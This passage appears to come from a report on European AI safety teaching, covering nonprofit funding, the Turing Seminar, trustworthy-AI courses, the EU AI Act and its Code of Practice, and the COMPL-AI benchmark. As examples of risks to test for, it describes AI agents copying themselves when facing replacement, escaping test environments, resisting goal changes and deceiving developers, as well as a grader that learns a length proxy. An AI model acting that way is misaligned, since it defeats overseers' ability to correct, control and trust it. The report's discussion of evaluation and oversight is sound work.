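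CeSIA has several donors, and some of its grants are unrestricted, so it can decide how to spend those. No AI company appears on its list of main funders, which supports its claim to be independent of the industry. It is less independent of its philanthropic funders, because an organisation with seven staff would have trouble replacing $1 million a year.

Kidd's grant to the Atlas is the only one for which the funder's reasoning is public. He wrote that he didn't know Grey well, recommended adding editors with experience in strategy and governance, and gave only the minimum the project needed to start. He wanted the field to grow tenfold to a hundredfold over the next ten to twenty years, and he thought student groups needed a ready-made curriculum to help with that. He didn't ask for the text to reach any particular conclusion, but he wanted it to bring more people into AI safety work, whereas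 a university also wants its students to be able to study a field and decide that its main claims are wrong.

Professors take money from the same funders. Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich has had grants from Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Fund, and a private foundation gave €100 million to the institute that employs the lecturers at Tübingen. But ETH pays Tramèr's salary whether or not he wins the next grant, so he can annoy a funder without risking his salary.

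### Can a campaigner teach the subject fairly?

Segerie is a campaigner as well as a lecturer. In September 2025, CeSIA and two partner organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on limits that no AI system may cross. CeSIA then planned to find a country to sponsor a resolution at the UN General Assembly and to pay for professional lobbying advice. Segerie has also worked on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

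An economist who campaigns for a carbon tax can teach environmental economics well, and students may learn more about AI policy from someone who has helped to write it. But a campaigner may have practised one side of the argument far more than the other, and students may hesitate to write a project against a position their examiner has defended in public.

There is some evidence of bias in the teaching material. Alejandro Acelas, who was planning to use part of the Atlas at a bootcamp, watched a talk based on its chapter on risks and thought it left out important details about two biology experiments. In one, students used language models to get instructions for ordering a dangerous pathogen. The talk didn't mention that the instructions contained critical mistakes and wouldn't have worked. In the other, researchers managed to order pieces of the 1918 flu virus. The talk didn't mention that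 a leading expert had advised them on how to get past the suppliers' checks. Both omissions made the danger look greater. Acelas still thought the talk was good, but he didn't want it to be participants' only view of the future of AI.

Interpretability was a large part of the seminar, but Segerie also criticised the field in an essay called "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability". CeSIA says it prefers to show failures that researchers have already demonstrated and generally avoids theoretical arguments about superintelligence. A student can check a demonstrated failure, as Acelas did.

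CeSIA recognised in 2024 that its work could widen the split between people who study AI ethics and people who study AI safety. It responded by inviting both groups to panels and round tables, and its later guests included the AI company Mistral and the French data protection authority. These events may help the public debate, but they don't show what happens in the classroom.

There is no known independent review of the seminar's balance. Doing one wouldn't be difficult, because the lectures are on YouTube and the textbook is free. A reviewer could list the main claims about catastrophic risk and check how often students also hear the best objection to each. Students in the MVA master's can get other perspectives from *Regulating AI* and *Responsible machine learning*, which are on the same list of modules.

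### What happens when a grant ends

The Atlas is the most exposed to a loss of funding. In early 2025, the project said it needed €47,000 to survive. Kidd had predicted that it would need long-term funding and a permanent home. If the money ran out, the text would stay online under a licence that lets anyone copy and edit it, but it would slowly go out of date. The project hoped that AI tools would help it keep up with new research, and admitted that it might otherwise have to cover fewer topics.

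The Turing Seminar is less fragile than its sponsors' finances suggest. It has run since 2022, even though Segerie moved from EffiSciences to CeSIA in that time. Its twelve to fourteen hours of lectures cost little, and Salle and Berger have shown that other people can teach it. The greater risk may be that CeSIA loses interest in the course. CeSIA aims to secure binding international rules within eighteen months, and could reasonably decide that its director has more important work than lecturing.

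Universities don't guarantee permanence either, since the courses in Bonn and Tübingen also depend on researchers who may not stay.

### Courses that academics run themselves

The lecture courses at ETH Zurich, Tübingen and Masaryk don't rely on a nonprofit for lecturers. They all have exams and are taught by people who publish research on the topics. But nonprofits put catastrophic risk near the centre of their courses, while ETH and Tübingen don't list it as a topic.

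Academic staff taught the Freiburg seminar with a nonprofit's free textbook, and the University of Tartu did something similar in 2023 with the AISF readings. This arrangement deals with several of the objections, because the lecturers don't depend on the nonprofit's grants and can replace the book if it goes out of date. Students can also criticise the textbook without criticising the person who grades them. But the lecturers have to know the field well enough to notice exaggerations in the book, which a lecturer new to alignment might miss.

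## The EU AI Act and the language of trustworthy AI

"Trustworthy AI" appears in the titles of courses in Zurich, Neuchâtel, Leiden and Graz. It became a term of European policy through a group of 52 experts that the European Commission appointed in 2018 from companies, universities and civil society. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, and the EU's AI Act adopted much of the vocabulary five years later.

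### From guidelines to law

The experts turned the idea of lawful, ethical and robust AI into seven requirements. Most of them have a counterpart in the Act. The last column of the table shows where the sessions in TU Graz's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a course from summer 2026, fit in:

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Nearest rule in the Act | Sessions at TU Graz |
|---|---|---|
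| Human agency and oversight | People can supervise and stop the system (Article 14) | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Monitoring, testing, shielding, verification |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality of the training data (Article 10) | None |
| Transparency | Information for users (Article 13), labels on AI-generated content (Article 50) | Explainability, watermarking |
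| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data (Article 10) | Fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95) | None |
| Accountability | Documentation, logs and quality management (Articles 11, 12 and 17) | None |

Alignment isn't one of the guidelines' seven requirements. The closest is technical robustness, under which systems should "reliably behave as intended". A chatbot that pursues high ratings doesn't meet that standard, but the guidelines discuss hacking, accuracy and fallback plans, not how a system might come to have the wrong goal.

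Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz and a member of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that he and a colleague were assigned to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, industry representatives insisted on removing the term "red lines", and the published guidelines use "critical concerns" instead. He called "trustworthy AI" a marketing story, arguing that only people can be trustworthy.

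The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a kind of product safety law. It sorted AI systems by what people use them for, with strict rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and few or none for most others. ChatGPT came out a year and a half later and did not fit this scheme, because the same model can write a poem, screen job applicants or help a hacker. The European Parliament and the national governments added a chapter on general-purpose models before they adopted the Act in 2024. Most of the text therefore deals with trustworthy products, and only this late chapter deals with what the most capable models might do.

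The law firm Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that Article 1 still gives the Act's purpose as promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Recital 27 restates the seven requirements and encourages academia, among others, to take them into account in voluntary good practice. Recitals explain a law but are not binding, so universities do not have to follow this one.

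### What the Act asks of a university

The Act matters to universities mainly as "deployers", its term for organisations that use AI. Article 4 originally required deployers, and the companies that provide AI systems, to ensure as best they could that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Commission's plan to simplify the Act would have dropped this duty and left the matter to the Commission and the member states (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Parliament and the governments kept a softer version of the duty.

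The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, relaxed the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. The legislators explained that the earlier, stricter duty had been a burden, especially for smaller companies.

A university that runs a chatbot to answer applicants' questions must help the admissions staff who operate it to understand the system. The duty also covers a student assistant who uses the chatbot to sort enquiries, because she does so on the university's behalf. It doesn't cover the applicants, or a history student who writes an essay with ChatGPT.

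A lecture on alignment could count towards the Act's AI literacy duty, because the Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of AI's risks and the harm it can cause. But a short online course would also be enough. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German learning platform AI Campus, recommends free courses such as "EU AI Act Essentials" for this purpose. The platform has federal funding for a project on AI skills at universities.

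Much stricter rules will apply when a university lets AI help decide about students. Annex III of the Act lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating what students have learned
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- watching for cheating during tests

Recital 56, in the copy on the website of the data-protection firm DATUREX, explains that the Act treats such systems as high-risk because they may determine the course of a person's education and career, and badly designed ones can repeat old patterns of discrimination. The university must follow the provider's instructions, keep logs, tell students that it uses the system, and assign competent, trained people to oversee it. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that this training duty, in Article 26(2), is still more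 specific than the softened Article 4.

The high-risk rules for education were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market before then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A grading tool that a public university buys in spring 2027 might therefore not have to comply until August 2030.

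A grading tool also shows how a system can satisfy most of the rules and still go wrong. Suppose the tool marks 2,000 first-year essays and agrees with lecturers about who passes in 94% of cases, leaving staff to review the other 120 closely. The data are balanced and the documentation is complete, but the tool has learned that long essays tend to be good. Once students notice, they pad their essays, and the tool passes weak work. The monitoring the Act requires would probably reveal that something had changed, but working out what the tool had learned is a specification problem, which an alignment course would teach.

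Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned universities from using AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An exam camera that flags students who look nervous would break the law.

The Act largely exempts research. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's opening articles, contains two relevant exemptions. The first covers systems developed and used only for scientific research. The second covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. Students who fine-tune a model on insecure code to study emergent misalignment need no permission under the Act. A professor can test a grading tool on old essays that lecturers have already marked, but the university becomes a deployer if the tool starts to decide this year's marks. Data-protection law applies in all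 these cases.

### Why no degree has to include safety

The Act does not oblige universities to teach safety or alignment. Article 4 covers people who operate AI for an organisation, and Article 26(2) covers those who oversee high-risk systems. The Commission and the member states must support AI literacy, but only for providers and deployers. The legislators suggested two European competence frameworks as guides, one for citizens in general and one for primary and secondary schools, but none for higher education.

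It would have been difficult for the Act to prescribe what universities teach. Its legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the internal market. Article 165 of the same treaty leaves the content of teaching to the member states and rules out harmonising their education laws. The EU can set minimum training for certain professions, and has done so for doctors, nurses and architects, because their qualifications have to be valid in other member states. A compulsory safety syllabus would be conceivable if "AI evaluator" became a profession of that kind, but the Act contains no such proposal.

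The AI Act puts indirect pressure on universities to teach AI safety, but not alignment in particular. A teaching hospital that uses AI to read scans, for example, has to train the doctors who oversee it, and may want its medical students to learn the same things. They would need to learn when that particular system fails, which is useful but far from scalable oversight.

### How loss of control entered EU rules

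The chapter on general-purpose models is the part of the Act closest to AI safety courses. All providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) dates these duties to August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine providers to August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) covers the start of that power.

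Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also test their models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, with a significant effect on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number as

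6 × parameters × tokens in the training data

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the line. The smallest GPT-2, the model from ML4Good's bootcamps, comes to about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ if participants train it on 10 billion tokens, which is more than a million times below the line. No student project will come under these rules by accident.

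The Act mentions alignment in Recital 110, which lists the risks that the legislators had in mind. These include weapons, cyber attacks, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and models that copy themselves or train other models.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns the Act's requirements into practical steps. Independent experts drafted it over three rounds, with comments from about a thousand participants. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security only to those with systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this another way. Most large developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

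The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model has to examine:

| Risk | Example of what testers might look for |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Whether the model helps a beginner past the hardest step in making a pathogen |
| Loss of control | Whether an agent that learns of its replacement copies itself to another server |
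| Cyber offence | Whether the model can break into a company's network without help |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model can change many people's beliefs by deceiving them |

The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and self-improvement. Metzinger's rejected red line covered much the same risk, but he wanted to ban uncontrollable systems, while the Code calls for companies to assess and limit the risk.

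For each risk, a company has to describe how the harm could occur, test the model, and compare the results with levels it set in advance. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Engineers who do this work need to understand dangerous-capability tests, deceptive behaviour and ways of limiting an uncooperative model. The AI Safety Atlas and the 2026 AISF course cover these subjects, and the Tübingen lecture covers them at least in part.

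The arrangement is weak because companies set the levels themselves. For example, a company might decide to stop a release if an agent escapes its test environment in more than 5% of attempts. If the agent escapes in 4%, the company can release it without breaking its own rule, but a user who runs the agent 100 times should expect about four escapes. The AI Office can object, which is one reason it needs staff who understand such numbers.

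### Courses built on regulation or trust

Few courses cover the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Courses that deal with regulation or trustworthiness mostly teach the older parts of the Act or leave the law out.

The clearest example of a course about regulation is outside the EU. Abraham Bernstein, a computer scientist, and Florent Thouvenin, a lawyer, introduced *Artificial Intelligence: Technology and Law* at the University of Zurich in February 2026. Students compared the EU's decision to regulate AI as a technology with the Swiss government's decision to adapt existing laws. They worked in groups of three or four that had to include both lawyers and computer scientists, and each group produced a paper of up to 10,000 words or a practical project, such as an app or a website.

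Each group presented for 20 minutes at a full-day workshop in May, followed by 10 minutes of comments from another group and 30 minutes of general discussion. At an hour per group, an eight-hour day without breaks has room for at most eight groups, or 32 students. The lecturers graded each group as a whole, so a lawyer could earn the same mark as a partner who wrote all the code, though he would have had to defend the result in front of everyone.

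Discrimination in admissions shows how differently lawyers and computer scientists work. A law can forbid it and let a court decide later what counts as discrimination, but a programmer needs a definition before the system runs. Students in Graz meet this problem in their session on fairness.

If 100 applicants from each of two schools apply for a degree, and 60 from school A and 30 from school B would pass it, a perfect admissions tool accepts exactly those 90 people. This is fair by one common definition, because everyone who would pass has the same chance of being accepted, but unfair by another, because the tool accepts 60% of one group and 30% of the other. Accepting 45 from each school instead would mean rejecting 15 applicants from A who would pass and accepting 15 from B who would fail. The EU AI Act requires checks for bias, and since 2026 it has also allowed deployers to use sensitive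 data such as ethnic origin for these checks where strictly necessary, but it doesn't specify which definition of fairness to use. Students who have seen this problem are better prepared for alignment, where it is even harder to write down what people want.

The TU Graz course begins with introductions by specialists, and then pairs of students present topics of their choice. The presentation counts for 60 of 100 points, and two earlier discussions with the lecturers count for the other 40. In 2026, one pair chose norm-compliant reinforcement learning, which means training a system to respect rules while it pursues a reward. This is close to alignment, but whether students discuss it depends on the topics they choose.

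The French *Trusted AI* advanced master's is for industry. CentraleSupélec's continuing-education arm and IRT SystemX, a research institute near Paris, designed it around the needs of companies in Confiance.ai, a French programme on reliable industrial AI. IRT SystemX's *Training the future experts of trustworthy AI* (2025) reports that the first cohort, in September 2024, had 12 students. It also quotes Marko Erman, chief scientific officer of the defence and aerospace company Thales, as saying that the degree met "an urgent demand".

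Participants learn to build AI into systems such as trains and aircraft. A central concept is the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which a system is supposed to work. A camera that detects obstacles on a railway might have a domain of daylight, light rain and speeds up to 120 km/h. Engineers test it thoroughly within these limits, and the driver takes over outside them. The method works well when the conditions are easy to list, but it is much less helpful for a chatbot, which people can ask about anything.

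IRT SystemX's *Trusted AI Advanced Master's Degree* lists modules on evaluating trust, on legal and ethical challenges, and on how designers and certifiers work together, followed by a project and a thesis at a company. The date of the next session is "to be determined".

In Germany, six publicly supported AI centres will run a joint certificate course for doctoral students on four Fridays in November 2026. One of them is the Tübingen AI Center, to which the lecturers of the *AI Safety* course belong. The agenda in BIFOLD's *2026 Certificate Course Responsible AI* has two sessions with the Act in their titles, one on bias in training data and one on putting the Act into practice. The organisers say that responsibility combines compliance with the Act, technical qualities such as fairness, and the attitude of the people involved. The course takes 22 hours including breaks, which is less than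 one ECTS credit.

Poibeau's *PSL Master in Artificial Intelligence & Society* (2025) also describes a whole degree, a two-year programme in Paris, taught in English, that combines machine learning with law, economics and philosophy and offers a second-year track in governance and societal impact. ENS Ulm is part of PSL, so the programme is a natural choice for students who want to combine the Turing Seminar's subject with law, though its short description doesn't mention safety.

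| Course | Latest confirmed | Participants | AI Act in the description? | Alignment in the description? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, *Technology and Law* | Spring 2026 | Law and computer science students | Yes | No |
| CentraleSupélec and IRT SystemX, *Trusted AI* | Cohort of September 2024 | Graduates and professionals | No | No |
| TU Graz, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* | Summer 2026 | Students, in pairs | No | No |
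| German AI centres, *Responsible AI* | Planned for November 2026 | Doctoral students | Yes | No |
| PSL, *Artificial Intelligence & Society* | 2025 | Master's students | No | No |

### COMPL-AI

In October 2024, researchers from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow released COMPL-AI, which they presented as the first technical interpretation of the Act for language models. They derived technical requirements from each of the 2019 guidelines' principles that also appear in the Act, then chose existing benchmarks to measure whether models meet them. One test, for example, checks whether a chatbot denies being human when asked, because the Act says that people should know when they are dealing with a machine.

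The researchers tested twelve well-known models and found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. They also found weaknesses in the benchmarks. Some requirements, such as explaining how a model reached an answer, had no good test.

Combining many tests into one score is also risky. A model that scores 0.9 on each of six principles has the same average as one that scores 1.0 on five and 0.4 on safety. A court wouldn't accept five good results as an excuse for a poor sixth, so a developer who wants to comply has to look at each score separately.

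COMPL-AI connects the Act with the evaluation topics in the ETH course on reliable and trustworthy AI. Both sides of the argument about how the Act affects teaching can cite it. It gives students a practical reason to learn about robustness and evaluation, but it came out before the Code of Practice and doesn't measure loss of control, so a model could score well on it while planning to deceive its developers.

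### Who does the checking

The AI Office needs people who can judge such tests. In a recital to the 2026 amendments, the European Union asked the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise", subject to the budget, but did not specify how many. The office may also appoint outside experts and auditors to help it supervise AI systems.

Outside contracts provide the most specific evidence of demand. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, split into six lots, including one on loss of control. It is unconfirmed whether the office has ever asked for job applicants who have taken an AI safety course, or whether it trains its staff with one. Segerie writes in his CV that former participants in CeSIA's and ML4Good's programmes now work at the office, but does not say how many.

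According to Segerie's CV, CeSIA contributed to all three rounds of the Code of Practice, and the final draft included some of its recommendations word for word, though he doesn't identify which ones. The CV also lists CeSIA as an evaluator of harmful manipulation for the AI Office from 2026 to 2028, in a consortium with Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp, where it focuses on risk modelling.

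Risk modelling means working out step by step how a capability could lead to harm. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to write to 100,000 pensioners. If 10% reply and 5% of those send money, there are 500 victims. A model twice as persuasive would raise the number to 1,000, while one that is no more persuasive but lets the gang write to ten times as many people would raise it to 5,000. An evaluator who measured only persuasiveness would miss the larger effect.

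It isn't unusual for people to help write a technical standard and then test against it, since few others understand it. But an organisation that has argued for strict rules on a risk may be inclined to find that risk. The consortium's partners may balance this, and the AI Office, not its contractors, decides whether a company has broken the law. CeSIA also gains income besides its philanthropic donations, though the size of its share is unconfirmed.

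Students of the Turing Seminar could benefit considerably, because their lecturer can explain from experience how an evaluation for a regulator works and may know who is hiring. It is unknown whether he has added this to the lectures, and contractors often have to keep the details confidential.

### Does the Act help or hinder alignment teaching?

One view is that the Act opens universities to AI safety. In France, AI ethics already had the academic approval that EffiSciences wanted for AI safety, and official language can give the study of loss of control the same approval. A lecturer who proposes a seminar on deceptive models can now justify it by citing a Code that the Commission published and the largest AI companies signed, instead of relying on online forums. Employers also need people who can carry out the Code's measures.

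The opposite view is that the Act steers universities towards compliance. The number of potential employers supports this view. Perhaps a few dozen companies in the world train models with systemic risk, while tens of thousands of European employers, hospitals and public offices use AI that the high-risk rules may cover. A department that follows the job market will train far more people to document a hiring tool than to test a model for deception. None of the courses in the table mentions alignment, which fits this pattern.

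There is little sign that the EU AI Act has changed what universities teach. ETH Zurich had taught robustness for almost four years before the Commission proposed the Act, and the descriptions of the Graz course and the French master's don't mention the Act. No university is known to have replaced alignment with compliance. The one replacement on record went the other way, when Florian Mai turned Bonn's module on AI ethics into one on AGI and its risks.

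The dedicated courses in Paris, Tübingen and Bonn exist because particular researchers wanted to teach them, and the Turing Seminar began before the EU AI Act had a chapter on general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments weakened the Act's AI literacy duty, so universities have less reason than before to offer safety courses as staff training.

The Act seems to have had little effect on alignment teaching so far. The steering argument is stronger as a prediction, because a student with room for only one six-credit elective has to choose between a course on compliance and one on alignment. Short modules reduce this conflict, and students in Paris can fit both *Regulating AI* and the Turing Seminar into their year.

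None of the five courses in the table mentions the Code. The opening argument would be much stronger if lecturers taught its safety chapter. Students could take a published model, write a loss-of-control scenario, set a limit in advance and test whether the model exceeds it. This exercise would particularly suit Zurich's mixed groups of lawyers and computer scientists.
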